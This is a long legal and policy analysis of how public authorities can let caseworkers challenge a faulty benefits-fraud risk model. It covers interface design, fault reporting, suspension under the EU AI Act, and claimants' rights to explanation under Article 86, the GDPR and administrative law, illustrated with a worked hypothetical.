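The agency would have to count decisions on right and wrong flags separately. Suppose that, out of 100 flagged claims, untrained caseworkers dismiss 42 of the 70 wrong flags and 6 of the 30 right ones, so they decide 66 claims correctly. After a course, they dismiss 49 wrong flags and 13 right ones. The agency could announce that its staff now catch 70% of wrong flags instead of 60%, but they still decide only 66 claims correctly. The course has made them more suspicious of the model without making them better at telling which flags are wrong. If a course instead led them to dismiss 56 wrong flags and still only 6 right ones,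 they would decide 80 claims correctly.

To reliably detect a rise from 60% to 70%, the agency would need about 350 decisions on wrong flags in each group. That would take 18 caseworkers per group with 20 wrong flags each, and in practice somewhat more caseworkers, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Test scores, confidence and attendance are also worth recording, to see whether any of them predicts better decisions. Repeating the test after six months would show how soon the staff need a refresher.

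## Tools and procedures for challenging a recommendation

Training can help a caseworker notice that a flag is wrong, but the software, the office's procedures and, for serious faults, the law determine what the caseworker can do about it. Dismissing the flag helps one claimant, reporting a recurring fault can help everyone it affects, and suspending the system prevents further wrong flags while somebody looks for the cause.

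The claim that scored 27% on the small points table can illustrate all of these. The claimant never moved, but the file contains another household's new address, and the office would not have flagged the claim without it. Suppose the mistake came from the software that imports addresses every night, which sometimes confuses flats in the same building.

### Disputing one flag

A caseworker who sees a risk flag may never check details such as the address, because the flag has already shaped how they read the file. The Dutch data protection authority warns of this in *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a guide it put out for consultation in March 2025. People give too much weight to what they see first, and a red risk score can suggest fraud where there is none. One remedy is to hide the score until the caseworker has recorded a provisional judgment.

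Researchers call this kind of design cognitive forcing because it makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs on 199 participants in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). One asked people to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

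*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) reports a less encouraging result from 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. The child welfare teams in Douglas County also formed a view before opening the score, and they hardly ever changed their minds. Deciding first seems to make people more independent of the AI without reliably making them better at telling when it is wrong.

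Hiding the score also achieves little if caseworkers receive only files that the model flagged. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests mixing in randomly chosen cases that the algorithm did not select. If the benefits office added 200 random claims to its 600 flagged ones, caseworkers would no longer know which files the model had flagged.

Another design replaces the recommendation with evidence on both sides. Miller (2023) argues for it in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, and Le, Miller and colleagues tested it in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). Participants who saw evidence for and against a hypothesis decided more accurately than those who saw a recommendation. They relied less on the AI, and were slightly more likely to rely on it too little. The benefits office would struggle to copy this design with its points table, which lists only factors that add risk. The best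 evidence in this claimant's favour may be a tenancy agreement that the model can't read, so the caseworker would have to supply that side of the case.

The screen could also show how uncertain the output is. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends confidence scores, but these are easy to misread. A claim flagged at 27% is probably in order, by the model's own estimate. If the software adds "high confidence" because the score is well above the threshold, a caseworker may think fraud is likely. "About 27 in 100 claims like this are irregular" would be clearer. Even clear figures may not improve decisions much, judging by the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined.

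None of these designs corrects the address. To correct it, the caseworker needs permission to change the entry and rerun the score. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a manager who immediately sees that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee but has no instructions for changing anything in the system. Rerunning a score is quick, but the argument for it is based more on logic than on experiments.

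The office should keep the original entry and score, since an official could otherwise edit a file until an unwelcome flag disappeared. The correction also has to reach the address register. If it changes only the model's copy, the next import will restore the wrong address and the model may flag the claimant again.

A second reader might catch the address if the first caseworker misses it. The second reader can review the first caseworker's decision, or both can assess the file without knowing the other's view. Reviewing is usually quicker, but the reviewer may defer to the first caseworker as easily as the caseworker deferred to the flag. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, favours independent assessments for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. It also includes a documented procedure for resolving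 disagreements.

The evidence for second readers is weaker than this advice suggests. The EDPS cites Schikora's *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2010), a bribery experiment in which having two people decide together increased corruption. That result does not support the advice, though it has little bearing on whether a colleague would spot a wrong address.

### Reporting a recurring fault

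Correcting the address and dismissing the flag protects the claimant, but the import software keeps making the same mistake. If it caused 24 of the 600 flags and twelve caseworkers share the work, each would see about two of these files, which look like ordinary clerical errors.

The office can find the pattern if caseworkers choose a reason code, such as "wrong address" or "explained by a document", whenever they dismiss a flag. If a normal batch contains two or three wrong addresses and caseworkers notice 14 of the 24 in this one, the fault will stand out. The form also needs space for a written comment, because a list of codes covers only the faults somebody has already thought of.

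Caseworkers accepted the flags on the other ten files, so those files don't appear in a log of overrides. Besides recording and analysing every override, the EDPS checklist also includes sampling the decision logs across different kinds of outcomes. At the 10% sampling rate it gives as an example, the office would on average find one of the ten. Sampling can show that a fault exists, but it won't identify everyone affected. Once the codes point to the address import, the office should check every flagged claim from the buildings concerned.

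Checking accepted recommendations matters most where officials rarely reject any. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. However, reviewing a sample of accepted recommendations comes too late for some people, because the decisions have already taken effect.

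Overrides may not reveal some faults, as in Allegheny County, where the call workers did not know that the tool was faulty. Recalculating a few scores from the original records every month would probably have exposed the fault well before February 2019.

Both regulators also suggest planting errors to test whether staff are paying attention. The EDPS takes the idea from X-ray screening, where software inserts fake threats into the images and tells operators whether they spotted them. The benefits office has little need for planted errors, since 70% of its flags are already wrong. The British barring service might benefit more, and its caseworkers could test themselves on fabricated referrals whose summaries omit something important, with no risk to real people.

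Recording challenges can discourage staff from making them. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes how a handbook for Polish job centres warned that the system recorded every change. A trainer also told staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". An office could reduce this fear by using the codes to look for faults in the system, and not to appraise individual staff.

An authority that keeps no records may be unable to prove that its officials reviewed a recommendation. The Dutch tax authority, Belastingdienst, listed three concerns in its response to the regulator's findings on its selection tools. One was that meaningful human intervention after selection was not always present, or that the tax authority could not yet demonstrate it. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gave the tax authority until 1 December 2025 to submit its plan for testing these tools.

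If the import software came from the supplier, other offices may have the same problem. Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system and, where relevant, inform the provider. A provider that serves thirty councils can compare their reports and work out whether a fault lies in its software or in one council's data. The office can usually send codes and totals without naming claimants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, requires the European Commission to publish guidance on providers' monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

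The fault may also affect some groups more than others, for instance if recent immigrants are more likely to live in large blocks of flats. The July amendment added Article 4a(2), which lets deployers in exceptional cases use sensitive data, such as data about ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only where strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. The provision explicitly creates no duty to look for bias.

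### Suspending the system

Suppose the office discovers that the import software, which the supplier provided as part of the system, has been mixing up households since January, leading caseworkers to cut several benefits. Under Article 26(5), as published by the European Commission, a deployer must suspend a system if the deployer has reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

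If a serious incident occurs, the deployer must also immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. Under the Act, an incident or malfunction is serious if, among other things, it leads to a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Article 26(5) does not require police and other law enforcement authorities to share sensitive operational data.

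An office reluctant to suspend its model could rely on the words "in accordance with the instructions". If the instructions required current addresses and the office supplied old ones, it was not following them. It would have to stop using the old addresses, but might claim that it did not have to suspend the model. Article 26(4) requires the input data that a deployer controls to be relevant and sufficiently representative. It does not mention accuracy, but data protection law requires personal data to be accurate.

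A high rate of wrong flags may not be enough to trigger suspension either. The Act takes its concept of risk from EU product law, where the test is whether the risk exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A model that selects claims for a careful check may remain acceptable even if 70% of its flags are wrong. The office would find it much harder to justify using a model that it knew was linking claimants to other people's addresses.

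The duty to suspend belongs to the authority, so a caseworker cannot invoke Article 26(5) to switch off the model. A written report still helps, because managers who have received one will struggle to claim that they had no reason to suspect a risk. The EDPS checklist goes further by giving operators "stop-the-line" authority to pause or halt the entire system, without fear of reprisal, when they suspect a systemic problem. In a benefits office, a short pause mostly delays some checks, but a child protection office would need another way to identify urgent reports before it gave every worker this power.

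If the office removes only the address indicator and keeps the rest of the model running, it could take on the provider's duties, because Article 25 assigns them to a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system. Asking the supplier to make the change would be safer.

Article 26(5) sets no rule for flags that a system produced before it was suspended. If the office leaves them in place, caseworkers will keep investigating people because of the system's fault. The Dutch mark for "deviating treatment" could affect a family's applications for years after the model selected one of them. A suspension procedure should therefore cover outstanding flags, any resulting marks, and decisions that may need reopening.

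The office needs logs to find the people affected. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If the fault began in January and the office discovered it in October, six months of logs would go back only to April. An office that can reclaim benefits years later should keep its logs longer. The caseworkers' reason codes need their own retention rule if the office stores them outside the AI system, because Article 26(6) would not cover them.

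### What the impact assessment must cover

An authority should decide who can suspend a system before putting it into use. It can do so as part of the assessment required by Article 27 of the AI Act, under which public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. According to the amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the assessment must include how the authority will implement human oversight according to the provider's instructions, and what it will do if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for internal governance and complaints.

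The authority must send the results to the market surveillance authority, normally on a standard form, and update the assessment when the facts change. Since July 2026, it can refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating them.

An office can describe its oversight without showing that it works. For example, the benefits office could write that "a trained caseworker reviews every flag" without stating how much time each caseworker has or how many wrong flags they catch. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum standard, which national authorities may exceed. An office that wanted to go further could include in its assessment the results of a test on old claims, a maximum caseload and the name of the manager who can suspend the model.

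### What the regulators' advice rests on

The Dutch authority published the final version of its guide in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, the guide includes documented policies and monitoring of override rates. The table compares the consultation version with the two EDPS documents.

| Subject | EDPS | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough time to review and intervene | Enough time for the kind of decision, with no ideal number of minutes | Research on time pressure, including in aviation |
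| Workload | A maximum per shift, and no other tasks during oversight | Questions about daily averages and minimum targets | Mostly judgment |
| Authority | A written power to override, and a power to halt the system without reprisal | Freedom to reject an output without punishment for a mistake | Case studies, such as the Polish job centres |
| Records | All overrides and a sample of decision logs | Override rates, complaints and objections | Mostly judgment |

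The EDPS writes that empirical evidence must drive the design of oversight, but some of its advice goes beyond the evidence it cites. For example, it suggests that showing the AI's output later can reduce automation bias, citing an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021). That experiment found that wrong advice made physicians' diagnoses less accurate, but it did not compare showing the advice earlier with showing it later.

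Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says it drew on European guidelines, academic literature, some court decisions and the experience of its own staff. Judgment is often good enough here. For example, it doesn't take an experiment to know that an official can't properly review a 60-page file in two minutes. Experiments would be more useful for choosing between a second reader and a forced pause, since an office may not have the resources for both.

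Neither regulator's advice determines whether an authority complies with the law. The EDPS wrote its checklist for EU institutions to assess themselves and rules out using it as a formal compliance test. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that organisations wanted clarification of the Dutch guide's legal status. Some also described certain algorithms as virtually impossible to follow, a problem that more time for each file would not solve.

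In its checklist, the EDPS advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm. This could rule out the benefits office's model, because caseworkers have to reject 70% of its flags. The office could argue that the model only selects files, so rejecting flags is part of its normal use, but this is convincing only if a flag has no consequences until somebody has checked the claim.

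### What the safeguards cost

Most safeguards take up some of the time the system was meant to save. Suppose a proper check of a flagged claim takes an hour. Checking 600 flagged claims would then take 600 hours. The times below are also invented.

| Safeguard | Extra work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional judgment before seeing the score | 3 minutes for each of 600 files | 30 |
| Reason code for every decision | 1 minute for each of 600 files | 10 |
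| Correcting data and re-running the score | 2 minutes for each of 42 files | 1 |
| Sample of accepted and dismissed flags | 1 hour for each of 60 files | 60 |
| Second reader for accepted flags | 30 minutes for each of 312 files | 156 |
| Total | | 257 |

The safeguards add about 43% to the work, bringing it to 857 hours. That is less than a tenth of the 10,000 hours it would take to check every claim by hand, but the office never had 10,000 hours. If it has only 600, it can check all 600 flagged claims without the safeguards or about 420 with them. About 54 of the 180 unchecked claims would be irregular if they were typical of those flagged, and probably fewer if the office skipped those with the lowest scores.

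The second reader accounts for most of the time required. Of the 312 flags that the careful caseworkers accept, 168 are wrong. If the second reader is as good as the first and makes mistakes independently, a second reading would spare about 101 more people a wrongful cut but miss 29 more irregular claims. The extra 156 hours come to roughly an hour and a half for each person spared, a small burden compared with an appeal or months without income. The benefit would be smaller if both readers tended to miss the same things.

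If an office adds these safeguards without reducing caseloads, staff may complete the paperwork without scrutinizing the recommendations. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many processed them without a proper review.

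An office with little spare staff time could start with reason codes and corrected scores, which take about 11 hours for 600 flags. It could then add a second reader for cuts that would leave a claimant with no benefit.

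## What the affected person can ask the authority to explain

A claimant who loses money because of a wrong flag must find out that there was a flag and what it was based on before they can contest the decision. Two rights in EU law can help. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an authority bases on a high-risk system's output, and Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR covers automated decisions.

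### The conditions of Article 86

Article 86 reached the AI Act late, as an amendment by the European Parliament in June 2023. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian social affairs ministry, call it the Act's only individual right for affected persons in the strict sense. The text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets three conditions:

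- The deployer took a decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system in Annex III. Safety systems for critical infrastructure don't count.
- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

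The phrase "on the basis of" in Article 86 is the hardest to interpret. Recital 171, part of the Act's preamble, refers to decisions that rest mainly on the output. Suppose a caseworker opens a file that an AI system flagged, finds undeclared income and cuts the benefit. The cut rests mainly on the income, so under the recital's wording the claimant may have no right to an explanation of the flag. Wendehorst and Dorffner read the phrase more broadly. They argue that Article 86 must reach further than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, or it would add nothing, and that it covers any use of an output that could materially influence the result. The flag arguably meets that test, because without it nobody would have opened the file. A recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it, so a court could adopt the broader reading.

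Most commentators say that Article 86 doesn't cover a tool that its provider has exempted as minor. Wendehorst and Dorffner agree, but add that a deployer can't avoid explaining a high-risk system by claiming to have used it only for a minor task.

A decision has legal effects if it creates, removes or changes someone's legal position. Cutting a benefit clearly has legal effects, and withholding a month's payment probably does too. Most commentators think the effect must also be negative. Many of the 420 people whom the hypothetical benefits office wrongly flagged would then have no right to an explanation, because a caseworker cleared them without interrupting their payments.

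The third condition depends on the person's own view. An office can't refuse an explanation on the grounds that the cut respected the claimant's rights, though it can still argue that the effect was too slight to qualify.

EU or national law can make exceptions to Article 86, as long as the national law complies with EU law. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. In consumer lending, for example, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) concludes that Article 86 is displaced by the Consumer Credit Directive's right to an explanation of a credit assessment. For public benefits, the main overlap is with the GDPR. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, argues that Article 86 does not apply if the GDPR's right to an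 explanation does. The article's wording is a little more generous to claimants, since Article 86 is displaced only "to the extent" that other EU law provides the right. If the GDPR explains the score but not the rest of the decision, Article 86 could arguably cover the remainder.

The article sets no deadline or form for the answer. BEUC wants official guidelines under which deployers would explain significant decisions without being asked, and would have to give reasons quickly if they refused a request. The consequences for an office that ignores a request are also unclear. Wendehorst and Dorffner point out that a claim for damages requires a loss, which will mostly be a worse chance of overturning the decision. In their view, whether a country must create separate penalties depends on whether people already have strong enough remedies against the decision itself.

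### Telling people that a system is in use

Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that the system is being used on them, because few people will ask about a system they have never heard of. For police systems, the information rules in the data protection directive for law enforcement apply instead.

This duty covers more people than Article 86 because it applies even if the decision has no significant effect and the system only assisted with it. The benefits office's model scores all 10,000 claims, so the office would have to inform all 10,000 claimants, not just the 600 whose claims were flagged. One line on the application form would probably be enough, because the office has to tell claimants only that it uses the system, not whether the model flagged them.

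A claimant who suspects an office used AI, but never received a notice, is in a weaker position. Wendehorst and Dorffner think the office should have to say something about how it reached its decision if there are objective signs that it used a high-risk system, such as frequent use of such systems in that sector. They would not demand much, because it is hard for an office to prove that it did not use a system.

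### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The European Union's July 2026 amendment left it unclear when Article 86 applies to the systems in Annex III. For these systems, the amendment postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III until December 2027, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Recital 40, which explains the delay, refers only to obligations in those sections.

On one reading, people have had the right to an explanation under Article 86 since 2 August 2026. Stanciu's *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung* (2025) gave that start date before the amendment, and nothing in the amended text changes it. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, states generally that obligations the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their dates. The wording of Article 86 could also support this reading, because it refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and the list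 itself has not been postponed.

The other reading is that the right exists but does not yet cover any system, because Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a December 2025 slide deck for member state officials, took this position. It said that provisions such as Article 86 "may already apply" but had no practical effect because nobody was yet subject to them. The slides discussed the Commission's proposal, which would have tied the start date to the availability of standards. The final law sets fixed dates instead but postpones the same three sections, so the reasoning still holds.

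The second reading is stronger. Article 6(3) excludes some of the systems listed in Annex III, so the listing alone does not settle whether a system is high-risk. While Article 6 is not in force, neither the office nor the claimant can say which systems Article 86 covers. The Commission's view doesn't bind the courts, though, and a claimant loses little by asking for an explanation now. The bigger obstacle is that Articles 13 and 26(11) are also postponed, so the office doesn't yet have to reveal that it uses a model, and the provider doesn't yet have to tell the office how to interpret it.

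Some claimants may have to wait much longer. Existing public-sector systems have a grace period until August 2030, which covers the whole Act, not just Chapter III, so it probably delays Article 86 as well. Recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation extends this grace period to later copies of the same type and model. A council that buys a copy of an old fraud model in 2028 could therefore owe its claimants no explanation under Article 86 until August 2030.

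### The GDPR and the €10 phone contract

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, people can already ask whoever controls their data whether it makes automated decisions about them. At least for decisions based solely on automated processing, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and ask about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of what an affected person can ask to have explained. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. It also sent her a score that, contrary to the assessment, suggested her credit standing was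 very good.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not a sufficient explanation, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, thought the agency had already done enough. The woman went to court again. An expert advised the Vienna court that the agency should at least disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also recommended that the agency provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much the GDPR requires.

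The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision was made and of its result. The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. An agency must give this explanation even if its system is complicated. The Court derived these requirements from the purpose of the right, which is to help people use their rights to give their view on an automated decision and contest it. They can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

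The words "actually applied" come close to requiring a faithful explanation. A fluent rationale from a language model would not meet that standard if something else had determined the score. The agency in Vienna also had to explain why its real assessment differed from the favourable score it had sent.

For profiling, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. For example, an office can tell the person what their score would have been without the wrong address, without disclosing its points table.

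The agency had also relied on trade secrets. The Court did not accept them as a reason for refusing outright, but it did not order full disclosure. If a controller believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A national rule that generally excludes access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austria's did, is incompatible with the GDPR. A council that rents a secret fraud score can't hand over information that the supplier never gave it, so it needs a contract clause that obliges the supplier to provide it.

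The Court was interpreting the right that applies to automated decisions, so if a caseworker really decides, the claimant may be unable to demand the logic behind the flag. They can still request a copy of their personal data. The Court observed that the woman could use this right of access to obtain the agency's credit profile of her. A benefits claimant could do the same, and might discover the wrong address even if no one explains the score.

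Another part of the Digital Omnibus package, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and access requests. It would let controllers refuse a request if someone abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Offices might try to use this against claimants who want their data to challenge a benefit cut. The German consultancy usd, in its guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, expects agreement on the remaining parts of the package in the first half of 2027.

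### How much Article 86 requires

No court has yet said how detailed an explanation under Article 86 must be. BEUC argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard also applies to Article 86 because both laws use the word "meaningful" and both concern a right to an explanation. It adds that the Court derived the standard from people's need to defend their rights, which is just as great under the AI Act. BEUC would go further and require the explanation to reveal possible breaches of the Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight, so that people can complain to a market surveillance authority.

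The GDPR requires information about the "logic involved", whereas Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An office could truthfully describe that role in one sentence, by saying that the model selected the claim for a check. On this narrow reading, the office would not have to explain why the model selected the claim.

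How convincing this is depends on the decision. If a caseworker cut the benefit because of a payslip, the payslip is a main element and the reasons for the flag hardly matter. If the office withheld a payment because of the flag, whatever produced the flag is surely a main element too. Recital 171 adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and a claimant can't correct a wrong address that the office never mentions. The text gives less support to BEUC's demand that the explanation expose failures of oversight, and few offices would volunteer that a caseworker had only two minutes for the file.

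Górski raises a different objection to technical explanations. A statement that someone's age contributed 40% to a refusal describes how the system arrived at its result, but does not show that the refusal was lawful. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how somebody reaches a conclusion and how they justify it, and argues that the right to an explanation must include the legal justification. The argument concerns consumer credit, but it fits benefits at least as well. The Dutch parents, for instance, needed to know which document was missing, not how the model had scored them. National administrative law often requires public offices to give the legal justification anyway.

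### A letter to a wrongly flagged claimant

Suppose a caseworker withheld the March payment of the claimant who scored 27%, and then found the claim was in order. The claimant asks why the money stopped. The letter below should satisfy both the GDPR and a demanding reading of Article 86. The details are invented, and bold type marks the sentences the caseworker could not write without information from the provider.

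| Sentence in the letter | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|
| On 3 March I withheld your payment for that month while I checked your claim. | Claim file |
| A computer model had selected your claim for a check, and I saw its score before I read your file. | Office records |
| **The model compares each claim with past claims in which our staff found an error.** | Provider's instructions |
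| **About 73 in 100 claims with your score of 27% turn out to be in order.** | Provider's test results |
| **Three entries raised your score: a late filing, a change of address, and a difference between your declared income and your tax record.** | Provider's points table |
| You have not moved, and the new address belongs to another household. | Claim file |
| **The software that imports addresses had confused your flat with another one in the building.** | Provider's fault report |
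| **Without that mistake your score would have been 15%, and the model would not have selected your claim.** | Provider's scoring software |
| I withheld the payment because your declared income was €200 a month below your tax record, which the benefit rules allow me to do while I check. | Claim file and benefit rules |
| Your employer's letter of 12 February explains the difference, and I should have read it first. | Claim file |
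| I have corrected the address and paid you the March benefit in full. | Claim file |
| You can object to my decision within six weeks. | Benefit rules |

Five of the twelve sentences depend on the provider, though an office that tracks the outcomes of its own checks could work out the figure of 73 in 100 itself. Without those five, the caseworker could still give the legal reason for withholding the payment and admit the mistake with the employer's letter. The claimant would also learn that the office had held a wrong address, but not that this address was the reason for the check. The shorter letter might be enough on the narrow reading of Article 86, but it would not be enough if the GDPR's right applied, for example because the office automatically withheld payment from every flagged claimant.

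The second sentence needs care because the caseworker can truthfully report when they saw the score, but probably can't tell how much it influenced them, and may sincerely believe it made no difference. A record of what was on the screen and when is more reliable than the caseworker's memory of their own reasoning. The letter also doesn't identify the other household, whose address is personal data too.

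With each decision, the office should store the score, the entries used to calculate it and the model version. If it waits until a claimant asks for an explanation, somebody may have corrected the address and the supplier may have retrained the model, so a new run would no longer show why the original run selected the claim.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that every explanation of an output come with a card that states in plain language what the explanation means and what its limits are. A provider could supply these cards as part of its duties under Article 13, and the authority could use them in its answers under Article 86. For the letter above, a card could provide the description of the model and a warning that the effects of the three entries can't simply be added together. The caseworker would still have to recalculate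 the score without the wrong address.

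## Giving reasons and making inquiries under administrative law

Article 86 and the GDPR may not help a claimant if a caseworker really made the decision, or if the model is old enough to fall under the grace period. National administrative law may still help, because it has long required many public authorities to give reasons for their decisions and to gather enough information before making them. Both duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk or uses AI.

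Dutch law states both duties in general terms. An authority must gather the necessary knowledge of the relevant facts and interests, and its decision must rest on sound reasons. By contrast, Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, notes in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, that public bodies in English law have no general duty to give reasons. A statute may impose one, and courts usually infer one if the decision resembles a judge's or if fairness demands it. In one such case, the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary who sets a prisoner's minimum term must show "how his mind is working".

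### Whether a flag can be a reason

The system's flag explains why the office checked a claim, but it can't justify cutting the benefit. Entitlement depends on facts named in the legislation, such as income, not on whether a claim resembles past irregular ones. Even if 95 of every 100 flagged claims were irregular, the office would still have to identify the rule that this claimant had failed to meet.

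Withholding a payment during a check is harder to classify. If the rules let an office withhold money when it has reasonable doubts about a claim, a flag that is wrong seven times out of ten is weak grounds for doubt. A difference between the claimant's declared income and tax record is a better reason, and the caseworker can give it without mentioning the model.

Sometimes the law makes a decision depend on the result of a calculation. If an authority may grant a permit only when a program's pollution estimate is below a limit, the estimate is the reason for the decision, and the authority must be able to defend the calculation.

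English law also forbids officials to hand over a discretion that Parliament gave them. Sales recalls a case in which the Home Secretary had acted as a "rubber stamp" on other people's advice. According to the lecture, an authority could lawfully use a system if the official exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. Using a tool that flags cases for closer examination may well be lawful, but an official whose only recorded reason is the flag would find it hard to show that any of these conditions was met.

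### Reasons written afterwards

Suppose a caseworker cuts a benefit because of a high score and then has a language model write the letter. The model finds the income difference in the file and cites the correct provision. Every sentence in the letter may be true, but it doesn't give the caseworker's reason for the decision.

English courts are wary of reasons given after a decision. If an authority had to give reasons when it made the decision, it usually cannot change or expand them later, particularly without a record from that time. Sales would be somewhat more flexible with automated systems, which often can't produce reasons immediately. But if the responsible official can't explain the output, Sales would have courts examine later reasons carefully. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American research group, compares the problem to pretext, where an agency's stated reason is not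 its real one. American judges must set aside arbitrary and capricious decisions, but these are difficult to identify if nobody can establish what produced the model's output.

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who has argued that rubber-stamping can sometimes produce good enough decisions at a tolerable cost when officials are overworked. In that case, AI could recommend whatever result similar past cases received and write the reasons too. The article also considers whether officials have a duty to think that they cannot delegate. Even if they can delegate it, writing reasons can make an official notice that the evidence doesn't support the decision. A model asked to justify a result that somebody has already chosen is less likely to detect the problem.

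Courts have overturned some decisions because of what appeared to be AI output. In *KMG Wires*, decided in October 2025, the Bombay High Court set aside an Indian tax assessment that relied on three court decisions that did not exist. The judges warned officials with such powers to verify AI results before relying on them. The assessment was also flawed because the tax officer had overlooked a supplier's reply. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, decided in June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case because it cited two fictitious cases. The trial judge had apparently signed a draft by the husband's lawyer, and the appeal judges suspected that the lawyer had used AI.

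Both mistakes were easy to prove because anyone can look up a citation. Comparable rulings about risk scores are harder to find, probably because an official can rely on a score without leaving a trace in the decision. In *Haghshenas* (2023), Canada had refused a man a work permit, and he objected that the officer had used Chinook, software that assembles information from applications. The Federal Court replied that an officer had made the decision, and that it would review the decision for reasonableness whether or not AI had contributed. This approach protects applicants against badly reasoned refusals, but not against a well-written refusal that relies on a wrong score.

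### The Tameside duty to inquire

The leading English case on whether an official found out enough before making a decision is a 1976 dispute about schools. Tameside council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. A newly elected council decided to keep the grammar schools, which left it little time to select pupils before the school year, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Education Secretary considered the change of plan unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the original one.

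Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains that Lord Diplock asked two questions about the minister's order. The first was whether the minister had asked himself the right question, which was whether the council was acting unreasonably, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The second was whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer that question. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers' help.

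A caseworker reviewing a flagged file must ask whether the claimant is legally entitled to the benefit, rather than whether the claim is risky. The caseworker must also take reasonable steps to answer that question, and has not done so if they never open the employer's letter.

Huq would extend the duty of inquiry beyond the facts of the case. If an AI system materially influences a decision, the authority should also make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable. The extent of those inquiries would depend on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the system.

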